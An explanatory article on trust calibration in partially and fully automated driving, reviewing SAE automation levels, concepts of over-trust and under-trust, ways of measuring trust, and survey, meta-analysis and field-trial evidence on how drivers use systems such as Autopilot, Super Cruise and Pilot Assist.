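# Trust calibration in automated and assisted driving

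## What does it mean to trust a driving system too much or too little?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an automated system and how well the system performs. The idea comes from research on people who operate automated equipment at work. It also applies to anyone who drives a car that can steer and brake by itself, rides in a vehicle with no human driver, or crosses the street in front of one. Any of these people may trust the vehicle more or less than its performance warrants.

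People trusted automation too much or too little before there were automated cars. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that supplies the field's most common definition of trust, describes two cases of too much trust. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Its example of too little trust is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

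### The SAE levels on one motorway trip

How much trust a vehicle deserves depends partly on which driving tasks it leaves to the person. Engineers classify vehicles by this division of labour using the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | What the vehicle does on the trip | Who watches the road | Who acts at the roadworks |
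|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns of a lane departure or brakes in an emergency | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Keeps its distance from the car ahead or stays centred in its lane, but not both | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | Does both at once | Driver, throughout | Driver, whether or not a warning comes |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives by itself in set conditions, such as the queue | System | Driver, after a takeover request |
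| 4 (driverless vehicle) | Drives the whole trip, if the motorway lies within its operating limits | System | System |
| 5 | Drives this trip and any other that a trained human could | System | System |

A takeover request is a warning from the vehicle that the person should resume driving. A system's operating limits are the roads, speeds, weather and situations its makers designed it for.

The duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the vehicle between Levels 2 and 3. A driver who watches a film is neglecting their task at Level 2 but using the system as intended at Level 3. The duty to step in when the system cannot continue passes to the vehicle between Levels 3 and 4. According to SAE Mobility Media's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’*, clearer wording on that boundary was one of the main changes in the 2021 revision. The boundary is still a little unclear. Walker,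 Forster and colleagues (2023) note in their review, *Trust in automated vehicles*, that many people expect Level 3 vehicles to need some way of making themselves safe when the driver does not respond, and that a Level 4 vehicle might occasionally ask a driver to take over.

Drivers can't easily feel the difference between Level 2 and Level 3, because on a clear motorway the wheel turns by itself at both levels. Stocker (2022) observes in *Driver Trust in Automated Driving Systems* that partial automation can already give drivers a sense of what full automation would be like.

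### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Vulnerability matters because nobody needs to trust a system if nothing of theirs depends on it.

Reliance is what the driver does, such as leaving the steering to the car and glancing up every ten seconds instead of every two. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. A driver may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and confidence in one's own driving also affect the choice.

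The idea that trust can be well or badly calibrated goes back to Muir's 1987 article on trust between humans and machines. Over-trust means trusting a system more than its ability warrants, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, means trusting it less. Over-trust can lead to misuse, where people rely on a system when they should not, and under-trust can lead to disuse, where they reject help they could safely have had. According to Stocker's summary, Muir later proposed that people arrive at their level of trust by comparing the persistence, competence and responsibility they perceive in a machine with what they expected of it.

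Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A driver can know a lot about one and nothing about another. For example, someone whose lane-keeping system has never failed on the motorway knows a lot about its performance, but may not know that its designers never meant it for country roads.

In a 2015 review, Hoff and Bashir distinguished three sources of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience. People with a trusting disposition do not necessarily over-trust. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with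 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See call this single laboratory result unexpected, but it is a reason not to infer over-trust from a personality test.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

A driver may trust a system the right amount on average but too much or too little in the situations that matter. Lee and See therefore describe the match between trust and ability by three properties. Calibration is how closely trust corresponds to the system's capabilities, which in the simplest case is the average match. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's ability changes. Specificity is how narrowly trust is tied to a particular function, mode or moment. With high functional specificity, a driver's trust reflects what each function or mode can do, and with high temporal specificity, it follows changes in ability from moment to moment.

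A driver's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be too high in some situations. Suppose, as an invented example, that a partial automation system handles 99.9% of lane-keeping situations (bends, merges, worn markings) but only 90% of encounters with a stopped vehicle. In a year, a driver meets 10,000 of the former and 20 of the latter. The system fails 10 times at lane-keeping and twice at stopped vehicles, an overall success rate of 99.88%. If the driver believes that the car copes "about 99.9% of the time", that belief is almost perfectly calibrated over the year as a whole, but it is too high for stopped vehicles.

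But the driver watches equally little in both situations and catches only half of the system's failures. The driver therefore misses five lane-keeping failures and one failure at a stopped vehicle. The chance of a missed failure per encounter is 1 in 2,000 for lane-keeping and 1 in 20 for a stopped vehicle, a hundredfold difference. To make the risk at stopped vehicles as low as the risk in lane-keeping, the driver would have to catch 199 of every 200 failures at stopped vehicles instead of one in two.

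This driver's trust has no resolution, because it is the same for both tasks even though the system's ability differs between them by almost ten percentage points. It also has no functional specificity, because the driver trusts "the car" as a whole rather than its lane-keeping and obstacle braking separately. A second driver, who rates the same system at 89.9% for lane-keeping and 80% for stopped vehicles, has excellent resolution but under-trusts the system by about ten points on both tasks.

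With better resolution alone, the first driver still would not know when to look up. A stopped vehicle can appear during ordinary lane-keeping, and a driver who is looking down will not see it. If the failure is silent, meaning the vehicle gives no warning, the driver has to watch closely enough to handle the worst that might happen in the next few seconds. This is why Level 2 requires the driver to watch throughout, even while the system is doing what it does best.

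### How experience corrects trust, and where it fails to

Walker and colleagues think that Hoff and Bashir's distinction between situational and learned trust is too unclear to be useful, and they propose a simpler division into expectations and calibration. Expectations form before the first drive, when personality, the media and other people give a new driver a mental model, meaning a set of working beliefs about what the system does and when it fails. This model produces an initial level of trust. In calibration, which repeats with use, the driver relies on the system in some situation, sees how the vehicle behaves, judges whether relying on it was right, and revises the mental model before the next occasion.

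The loop can only correct beliefs about situations a driver meets. The review therefore measures experience by the variety of those situations rather than by hours or kilometres, so a driver who has covered ten thousand kilometres of gentle motorway curves still counts as inexperienced. Its example is a road study by Beggiato and colleagues, in which 15 newcomers to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and settled after the fifth. Limitations they had read about in the manual but never met on the road tended to drop out of their mental models.

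In the invented example, the chance that a driver has seen no failure after five stopped vehicles is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so most drivers would have seen nothing to correct them. A more reliable system makes this problem worse because each driver sees fewer failures. Walker and colleagues connect this with Bainbridge's 1983 "ironies of automation", the observation that a more advanced control system makes the human operator's contribution more crucial. They add that other activities during the drive hinder calibration because a driver who is reading, for example, does not see what the vehicle does.

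They would also include the driver's belief that he or she can regain control if the system fails. This seems right, since a driver who knows that the system handles stopped vehicles poorly may still look away because they overestimate their own ability to brake in time.

### A driver watches, a rider boards, a pedestrian steps out

Over-trust leads people to act differently depending on their role. The driver of a partially automated car continuously decides how closely to watch. A robotaxi rider mostly decides whether to board, and has few safety decisions to make after that. A pedestrian has a few seconds to judge whether to step out in front of a vehicle they may never have seen before. Feng (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, noting that a passenger in a driverless service can set destinations and talk to the vehicle without having to be ready to drive,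 while people outside often have no established relationship with it.

A rider who under-trusts a good service misses a safe trip, and a pedestrian who under-trusts a yielding vehicle waits at the kerb. Over-trust has far worse consequences for the pedestrian than under-trust.

Walker and colleagues argue that over-trust is less of a concern at Levels 4 and 5, where the main risk is that people will not use the system. This is plausible for riders, who have no monitoring task to neglect. It is less convincing for pedestrians, who can step out too late in front of a vehicle at any level. Riders can also believe that a driverless vehicle copes with conditions it handles badly. Walker and colleagues caution readers not to take the relationship shown in their review's diagram as linear or direct.

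### Not everyone who looks away over-trusts the car

If four drivers using partial automation each looked at a phone for six seconds while their car approached a stopped van, a cabin camera would record the same behavior in all four cases.

- The first is sure that the car will brake. This is over-trust.
- The second has no particular view about the car. A message arrived, and this driver would have read it in a car with no automation at all. This is distraction.
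- The third believes that the system is on, when it switched itself off at the last bend. This driver may have an accurate idea of what the system can do and a wrong idea of whether it is doing it, which is mode confusion.
- The fourth knows that the system misses some stopped vehicles and has decided to take the chance. This is knowing misuse.

The last case is not misuse in Lee and See's sense, because their definition covers only people who violate the system's assumptions *inadvertently*. A fifth possibility is ordinary loss of vigilance, which is among Bainbridge's ironies and may affect even a driver with realistic beliefs and good intentions.

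The distinction affects which remedy would help. Telling the first driver about stopped vehicles might help, but the fourth already knows about them. The third needs a clearer sign of whether the system is on. The second driver's behaviour is most usefully compared with how the same person drives manually. Telling the cases apart requires evidence of what the driver believed just beforehand, which crash records seldom contain. Walker and colleagues observe that researchers can often interpret slow reactions and poor awareness as over-trust, but a slow reaction on its own fits all five explanations.

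### What the measures of trust miss

Trust is an attitude, so the only direct way to learn about it is to ask people, which researchers mostly do with questionnaires. Stocker lists several, including a 12-item scale by Jian and colleagues and a 19-item one by Körber and colleagues with subscales such as reliability, familiarity and understanding. Questionnaires miss changes during a drive unless researchers repeat them very often. A single score for "the system" also cannot show resolution or specificity. The driver in the invented example would give one high score that was nearly correct.

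A trust score alone does not show how much trust is too much. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to establish how to interpret scores on one general trust scale. In two sets of surveys, about police facial recognition and biometric payment, they asked 938 people to complete the scale and also describe their trust in words. They treat "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of over-trust and regard moderate to high trust as the healthy range. These interpretations are sensible prompts for further questions, but they are based on a general view of technology, not on measured error rates, and the right range for driving systems varies from car to car.

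Behaviour gives a finer record in time, and each kind has a gap:

- **Gaze.** Drivers who trust a system more tend to monitor the road less, and Hergeth and colleagues found a strong relationship between the two in automated driving. Gaze shows where the eyes point and not what the driver has taken in. Feng gives the case of a vehicle that asks its driver to look ahead at roadworks: the glance that follows may reflect understanding or mere compliance.
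- **Secondary tasks.** How deeply a person gets into a film or a game shows how much attention they have withdrawn from the road. It also depends on how good the film is, and at Level 3 the activity may be perfectly appropriate.
- **Hands.** Hands off the wheel may show confidence, but hands on it may only show that the driver wants to silence an alert. Either way they leave open where the driver is looking.
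- **Takeovers.** Stocker describes presses of the brake and accelerator as an indicator of trust that is precise in time. But drivers also take over to reach an exit or because they enjoy driving, and a driver who does not intervene may have noticed nothing.

In a study that Stocker cites, gaze and skin conductance together predicted drivers' reported trust better than either did alone. But this still predicts only what drivers report, and none of these measures shows whether they are ready to take over. Feng points out that a person can willingly hand over the driving but be unable to take it back, or distrust the automation and be able to step in.

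Walker and colleagues write that many methods for measuring trust lack objectivity, reliability or validity, and that some may measure a different construct, such as acceptance or comfort. Researchers disagree on whether distrust is a separate dimension or the low end of trust, because the apparent second dimension may come from the negative wording of some questions. They call for validated scales, repeated measurement, and a clear statement of which system and which situations a study concerns. They do not rank the measures, but provide a table of methods and quality criteria with empty cells for each research team to fill in with "low", "mid" or "high" for its own study. Because most studies have taken place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt, they also want more data from real roads.

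Calibration relates trust to a system's ability, so a study that measures only trust cannot show that anyone trusts the system too much. Walker and colleagues nevertheless prefer a researcher's assessment of the balance between trust and ability to an objective measurement, because they consider assessment more informative about how, why and when people use automation. That may be true for explaining behaviour, but the claim that drivers *over*-trust a system requires knowing how often the system fails and in which situations.

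Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a related objection about AI decision support, arguing that calibration presupposes a known and stable standard of correctness, which many real decisions lack. They accept calibration for well-defined problems, and keeping a car in its lane is much closer to one than most of what they discuss. Stability is the harder condition to meet on the road, because a software update can change a car's failure rate overnight. Researchers who measured drivers' trust before the update and the system's ability after it would be comparing trust in one system with the ability of another.

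## Do drivers rely on partial automation more than it deserves?

Drivers look away from the road more when partial automation is on than when they steer the car themselves, and in 2021 many owners were comfortable not watching the road at all. It is harder to say how much of this is overreliance, because few of the studies recorded how often the cars would have failed without the driver.

### What owners believed in 2021

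The most detailed account of owners' beliefs is *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. The study surveyed 604 owners by phone and online between January and November 2021. About 200 each used General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist, and Tesla's Autopilot. All three were Level 2 systems, but only Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, under certain conditions. The cars have changed since the survey.

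| Share of regular users who... | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| were comfortable letting the system drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| texted at least sometimes, system on / off | 49% / 14% | 19% / 10% | 44% / 18% |
| thought texting safe, system on / off | 60% / 2% | 14% / 2% | 32% / 3% |
| looked away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes, on / off | 54% / 12% | 22% / 10% | 44% / 19% |
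| had ever needed to intervene suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 23% | 48% |

The institute announced the results in the first row under the title *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). The title goes a little further than the question, which was about what people were comfortable with, not what they did. Most of the comfortable drivers drew some distinctions between roads. Depending on the brand, 75% to 95% of them named free-flowing traffic on limited-access highways, while only 5% to 13% named bad weather. But 43% of the comfortable Autopilot users included low-speed local roads.

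Some owners text whatever they are driving, like the driver in the phone example who would have read the message in any car. The "off" figures give a rough idea of how many do this. That habit doesn't explain the rise among Autopilot users from 18% with the system off to 44% with it on. Some of the rise may come from the roads, since people tend to switch these systems on where driving is easy.

Some drivers seem to misuse partial automation knowingly. Among Autopilot users, 44% texted with the system on but only 32% called doing so safe, so at least 12% texted without calling it safe. Among Super Cruise users, 49% texted and 60% thought it safe, which fits over-trust better.

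The reports of sudden interventions can't be read as a failure rate, because the question covered the whole time someone had owned the car, and 59% of Autopilot users had owned theirs for more than 25 months, against 30% of ProPILOT Assist users. What counts as unexpected also depends on what the driver expected. When they last had to intervene suddenly, 53% of the affected Super Cruise users had at least one hand on the wheel, compared with about three-quarters of the affected users of the other two systems. Between 9% and 16% said they had been doing something that took their eyes off the road.

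The brand differences cannot be attributed to the systems alone, because the users and the survey methods also differed. Of the Super Cruise users, 61% were 55 or older, against 31% of the Autopilot users. In addition, 180 of the 200 Super Cruise users answered by phone, while two-thirds of the Autopilot users answered online, and people may admit different things to an interviewer than on a web form. Mueller and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate the effect of the driver from that of the design. ProPILOT Assist's design may encourage drivers to stay involved, because it keeps helping when they steer within the lane. Autopilot's steering support switches off when the driver steers, and Super Cruise's pauses. IIHS suspects that the marketing and the names also play a part, and a later section discusses both.

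Small percentages in the survey are weak evidence. Of the Autopilot users, 6% said they slept at least sometimes while driving with the system *off*. Some of those answers must be careless or jokes, so the 10% figure for sleeping with it on is also hard to believe.

Owners can also be wrong about whether the system is helping at all. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which regular users tended to think their system kept steering with them during a manual manoeuvre, even if it did not. This is mode confusion, as in the earlier example.

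### Workload, gaze and secondary tasks across 41 studies

Owners' reports do not establish where they look while driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled experiments that compared manual driving with partial automation. Their meta-analysis covers 41 peer-reviewed articles (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants. They excluded studies that covered only Level 3 automation and studies that gave drivers a secondary task in only one of the two modes.

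To combine different measures, they expressed each result as a standardised mean change, the difference between the two modes in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Independent samples | Pooled difference (95% interval) | Sign of publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | 0.04 higher in manual driving (interval includes zero) | Yes |
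| Looking away from areas relevant to driving | 17 | 0.51 more with automation (0.29 to 0.73) | No |
| Secondary tasks, such as texting | 10 | 0.28 more with automation (0.05 to 0.51) | Yes |

Supervising partial automation seems to be about as demanding as driving manually, at least on average, though the result depends partly on how workload is measured. Drivers who had a secondary task in both modes rated manual driving as clearly harder (0.58), while those without one reported no difference. In tests that required a response to a signal every few seconds, drivers were slightly slower or less accurate under automation (0.13). Researchers usually read slow responses as a sign of overload, but Vasta and Biondi note that an under-occupied driver may also respond slowly.

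The gaze result is the best supported of the three. It did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and the test for publication bias showed no sign that small studies with large effects had inflated it.

There is still some doubt about what these glances mean. The analysis counts the instrument panel as irrelevant to driving, but a supervising driver has good reason to check there whether the system is on. Glances to off-road areas other than the panel also rose, by 0.40, but that category includes measures of how widely drivers look around, and drivers who look around more are not always inattentive. In one of the pooled simulator studies, by He and colleagues, drivers using automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues to what the traffic would do next.

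The evidence on secondary tasks is much weaker than the headline figure suggests. Three simulator samples show a large increase (0.76), but the seven road samples show a small one that could be due to chance (0.11). Simulators probably exaggerate the effect because nobody can get hurt. The road studies may understate it because in most of them researchers watched the drivers or restricted the use of devices such as phones.

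### Why single studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because "looking away more" can mean different things. In a study by Gaspar and Carney, ten drivers took longer glances at the touchscreen with automation on, but the average total time their eyes were off the road did not change. Noble and colleagues followed 19 drivers for up to a year and found more glances and more total time off the road, but no change in the average length of a glance. Both results are compatible with drivers relying on the system more, but researchers who reported only one of the measures could have concluded that drivers were not looking away more.

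Results also depend on which drivers are studied. Dunn and colleagues found more visual and manual secondary tasks under automation in a sample of 30 people but no difference in a sample of 120. In two other studies, only drivers with experience of partial automation did more secondary tasks when it was on (see the next section). Results vary with the length of the drive too, but in no consistent direction.

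Most experiments also tell people when to use the system. Cooper and colleagues ran the one study that compared this with free choice, and found that drivers did fewer secondary tasks when they chose the mode themselves than when researchers assigned them either manual driving or automation. The study had only 30 participants, but it is a reason to be careful about applying results from assigned-mode experiments to ordinary owners.

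An earlier synthesis by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, suggested a much larger reduction in workload. Across 32 studies, self-reported workload averaged 43.5% in manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% in what they called highly automated driving. In 12 studies, drivers of highly automated cars completed 261% as many tasks on an in-vehicle display as manual drivers did. But they counted any system that controlled both speed and steering as highly automated, including systems that did not require the driver to keep watch. This mixture and the reliance on self-reports probably explain many of the differences from the 2025 result. Their more useful finding for supervision is that automation improved drivers' awareness of their surroundings if they were motivated or instructed to look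 for things, and worsened it if they took up other tasks.

### Glances in owners' own cars

Recordings of people driving their own cars avoid some of these problems. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) modelled where drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off on the highway, using 290 cases, none of them an emergency. With Autopilot on, drivers' off-road glances were longer and went less often to places that matter for driving. The most frequent and longest off-road glances were down or to the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer in between.

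At 110 km/h, a car travels about 61 metres in two seconds. US guidelines from 2013 treat single glances away from the road of more than two seconds as a sign that a task is distracting, although regulators wrote the guidelines for manual driving.

The comparison tends to exaggerate the effect, because a driver who has just taken control usually has some reason to, such as an exit or a slower car ahead, and would be looking at the road more carefully at that moment anyway. A second paper from the same team, *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), helps by examining what happens when drivers switch Autopilot on. Among 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing traffic, glances downwards and to the centre of the dashboard increased immediately after they switched it on, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%.

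A change in attention that appears as soon as drivers switch on the automation is unlikely to be a slow loss of vigilance. Drivers seem to have handed some responsibility to the car at that moment. Some may instead have switched it on because they wanted to look at the screen. Either way, they relied on the car to compensate for their inattention.

### The case that Autopilot drivers stayed vigilant

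Fridman and colleagues (2019) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They judged drivers by whether they responded in time when it mattered, which they called functional vigilance, rather than by how much they looked at the road in general. From recordings of 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off, they picked out 8,729 "tricky situations". Several people reviewed each one until they agreed on whether the driver had anticipated or responded to it in time, and they classed the driver as functionally vigilant in every case.

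Rei's *MIT Study*, a reader's summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives a slightly lower count of situations and some further figures. The cars covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the situations and responded promptly once it had in 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell under "other". No driver responded slowly or missed a situation.

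This is good evidence that the drivers stayed involved in the driving. It also fits the glance studies better than it might seem to, because drivers can look away on an empty stretch and look up again as traffic thickens. If they do this well, average gaze measures will make them seem more careless than they are.

The researchers started from moments when Autopilot disengaged, so their sample probably favoured drivers who noticed hazards. If a driver failed to notice a hazard, left Autopilot on and was lucky, there was no such moment to review. The judgements of timeliness were also subjective, and The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* points out that the data included no crashes.

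Even if the count of zero misses is accurate, the true miss rate could still be high enough to be a problem. When something happens zero times in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. Here that limit is one missed situation in about 2,900, or one in every 37,500 miles on Autopilot. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year and uses Autopilot for the same share of them as the drivers in the study would miss about one situation in nine years, and could fairly be called vigilant. But 100,000 such drivers would miss about 11,000 situations a year. Most of these would not end in a crash, but the study was far too small to estimate how many would.

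### When is looking away too much?

Looking away more is over-reliance only if the system's ability does not warrant it, and some extra looking away may be warranted. According to de Winter and colleagues, someone steering by hand has to look at the road and correct the steering at least every three seconds. If a car reliably keeps its lane, the driver can look away for longer without drifting out of it, but may still miss a stopped vehicle. This is the problem of specificity from the invented example.

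It is fairly safe to conclude that owners who were comfortable not watching the road at all were over-trusting the systems of that period, whatever the exact failure rate. Mueller and colleagues write that none of these systems could replace the driver at any point. Fridman and colleagues' figures work out at a tricky situation about every 13 miles on Autopilot. These were not necessarily failures, because drivers who take over early never find out whether the car would have coped. Super Cruise also disengaged on its own about once every 21 miles in Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), which recorded 265 such disengagements among 14 drivers in 5,514 miles.

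Super Cruise users may watch the road more than their stated beliefs suggest. In a survey, 76% of users thought it safe to look away for more than a few seconds, but before those Super Cruise disengagements, the median share of glances on the road was 0.91. The camera that checks the driver's gaze may explain some of this discrepancy, as may differences between the study's 14 volunteers and owners in general.

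These studies cannot show whether a driver relies too much on the automation in the more ordinary case, where the driver still watches the road but looks away more often and for longer. They would need to record where the driver looks together with the hazards that the car would have missed.

Newer systems need fewer interventions in many conditions, but this does not mean that drivers can safely look away more. In an invented example, an older car misses one hazard every 100 miles, and its driver, who has learnt to expect this, catches 99.9% of them. One hazard gets past both of them every 100,000 miles. A newer car misses one hazard every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and catches only 80%. One hazard now gets past both of them every 50,000 miles, twice as often as with the older car. The driver of the newer car would have to catch 90% to match the older car's rate.

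In this example, the answer would change if the car alone missed only one hazard every 100,000 miles, because a driver who never looked up would then be as safe as the careful driver of the older car. Looking away would still break the rules of a Level 2 system, but it would be harder to call it over-trust.

So the result depends on whether attention falls faster than failures do. There is some reason to worry that it might. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* describes studies of highly automated cockpits in which better automation was harder for pilots to monitor. More recently, InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* mentions work by the American motoring organisation AAA indicating that drivers still have to step in regularly in real traffic. Jessica Jermakian of IIHS says in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* (2026)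 that the institute's data show no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and that people are more likely to be distracted when using them. These brief press accounts do not give failure rates for particular cars. A later section covers crash data, which bear on the question more directly.

### Owners who leave the system off

All the survey figures above leave out people who hardly use the system. While recruiting, Mueller and colleagues turned away 256 owners who said they "never" or "almost never" used the partial automation in their cars, compared with 604 regular users. This suggests that disuse was common, although the count is only a by-product of screening, has no breakdown by brand, and does not come from a random sample of owners.

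The over-trust figures also depend on whether non-users are counted. Across the three brands, about 215 of the 604 regular users, or 36%, were comfortable not watching the road. If none of the 256 non-users felt the same way, which seems likely but is a guess, the share among all 860 owners would be 25%.

Nobody asked the non-users why they didn't use the system, so it is unclear how many of them under-trusted it. Some may have tried it once, disliked how it braked and never used it again. Others may enjoy driving, or make only short trips in town. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) examines why Tesla users switch the system off, which is different from never switching it on. A driver who switches it off at a difficult junction and on again afterwards may be calibrating their trust fairly well.

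It is also unclear whether non-users lose as much as Lee and See's paper-mill operators did. Mueller and colleagues describe the evidence that partial automation improves safety as mixed, and the pooled studies found no overall reduction in mental workload. An owner who leaves the system off because they find supervising the car as tiring as driving it may have judged the system correctly.

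## How does a driver's trust change over months of use?

New users of driving automation usually come to trust it within a few hours of driving. In several month-long trials, some drivers also did more non-driving tasks as the weeks went by. Drivers learn a lot from experience about how the system normally behaves but very little about its rare failures, because few drive far enough to see one.

### What 10,000 uneventful miles rule out

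Suppose that a system has the same small chance *p* of failing in every mile. The chance that it gets through *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were high, a long run without failures would be unlikely, so a driver who has had such a run can rule out the highest values of *p*. By convention, statisticians draw the line where the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

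(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three.

After 10,000 miles without a failure, a driver can be fairly confident that the system fails no more than 3 times in 10,000 miles, or about once every 3,300 miles. But the same record is compatible with a system that fails on average every 4,000 miles or every million.

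A driver's own crash-free miles are weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose that people driving by hand crash once every 500,000 miles (a round figure for illustration, since the real rate depends on the roads and on whether minor crashes count). To rule out with 95% confidence that a system crashes more often than that, a driver would need 1.5 million miles without a crash, which would take 125 years at 12,000 miles a year. A system that crashed as often as human drivers would have a 98% chance of getting through 10,000 miles without a crash, and one that crashed ten times as often would still have an 82% chance, so a driver who has gone that far without a crash has learned almost nothing about which of the two they own.

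Drivers can learn about frequent failures much more easily than about failures that are both rare and silent. Super Cruise, for example, disengaged often, which gave its drivers plenty of chances to learn when to expect it.

The calculation also overstates how informative experience is, because it counts all miles equally, even though commuters mostly drive the same few roads.

### Trust settles early, and drivers forget limits they never meet

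In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues report that newcomers' trust in adaptive cruise control settled after five drives, which totalled only 185 km and three and a half hours. Their trust did not fall again during the study.

Even if those 185 km (115 miles) had passed without any failure, the rule of three would have excluded only failure rates higher than one per 38 miles. So the drivers can't have based their trust mainly on a record of how rarely the system fails. The owner's manual, which they all read at the start, probably contributed, and how smoothly the car drove may have too.

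A simulator experiment that Beggiato and Krems published in 2013 helps explain how drivers forget a system's limits. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes how three groups of 17 people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, all with the same adaptive cruise control. Each group had read a different description of the system, one that was correct, one that left out its problems, or one that added problems that never occurred. During each drive they also did a visual task, and the researchers took a drop in the drivers' work rate as a sign that they expected trouble.

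Drivers given the correct description cut back on the task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers whose description left out the problems did so only after experiencing one such situation, and their trust fell over the three drives. Drivers given the over-cautious description had begun to forget the imaginary problems by the second drive, which made them less alert.

These drivers were right to forget problems that did not exist. But in the road study, the limits came from the owner's manual, and drivers also forgot the ones they never encountered. A driver whose car has never shown a particular weakness can't easily tell whether the weakness is imaginary or the situation that would reveal it has not come up yet.

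Trust may also fall when people are away from the system. *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports two simulator experiments with takeover requests, in which trust rose during the short-term interactions. Four months later it had dropped, but it was still higher than before the experiment. This drop isn't necessarily a correction, because participants who had no automated car in the meantime would have had no new evidence about it. Their enthusiasm may have worn off. The result suggests that a trust score taken at the end of a session overstates how much people will trust the system months later.

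### A month with a Volvo or a Range Rover

Trials in ordinary traffic have mostly measured drivers' attention rather than their trust. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires hands on the wheel, and ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control alone.

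IIHS has corrected the results it first announced in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). It found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo video and had all of it recoded. According to the corrected announcement, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The revised paper, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues' *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), covers only the Volvo drivers because the Range Rover data had not gone through the same checks. In the original version, the Range Rover drivers looked at or picked up their phones more often with adaptive cruise control on, and this difference grew over the month, but they did not text more.

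The figure of 17 probably compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, rather than late use with early use. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same ten Volvo drivers again, together with 19 new ones. For the original ten, the odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 17.4 times as high as in manual driving, and 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. The share of time hands-off rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, a large increase, but the drivers still held the wheel most of the time.

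The 29 drivers fall into three groups because Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the three years of the study. The table covers driving on limited-access highways at more than 25 mph. "Distracted" means using a phone or the car's controls by hand, eating, grooming and similar activities.

| Software in the car | Total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 / 3–4 | Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 / 3–4 | Time distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 / 3–4 |
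|---|---|---|---|
| Original (10 drivers) | 1.6 / 1.0 | 5.7% / 18.8% | 12.1% / 16.8% |
| After the 2017 update (10 drivers) | 2.4 / 0.6 | 7.4% / 24.7% | 12.8% / 9.6% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 18.0 / 7.9 | 31.8% / 33.7% | 15.2% / 18.7% |

The increase in distraction was measured over very little driving. With the original software, ten people used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total in the last two weeks, so the 6.2% of hands-off time is less than four minutes. After the 2017 update, the 24.7% of time spent distracted is about nine minutes. A few long episodes by one or two drivers could produce changes of this size.

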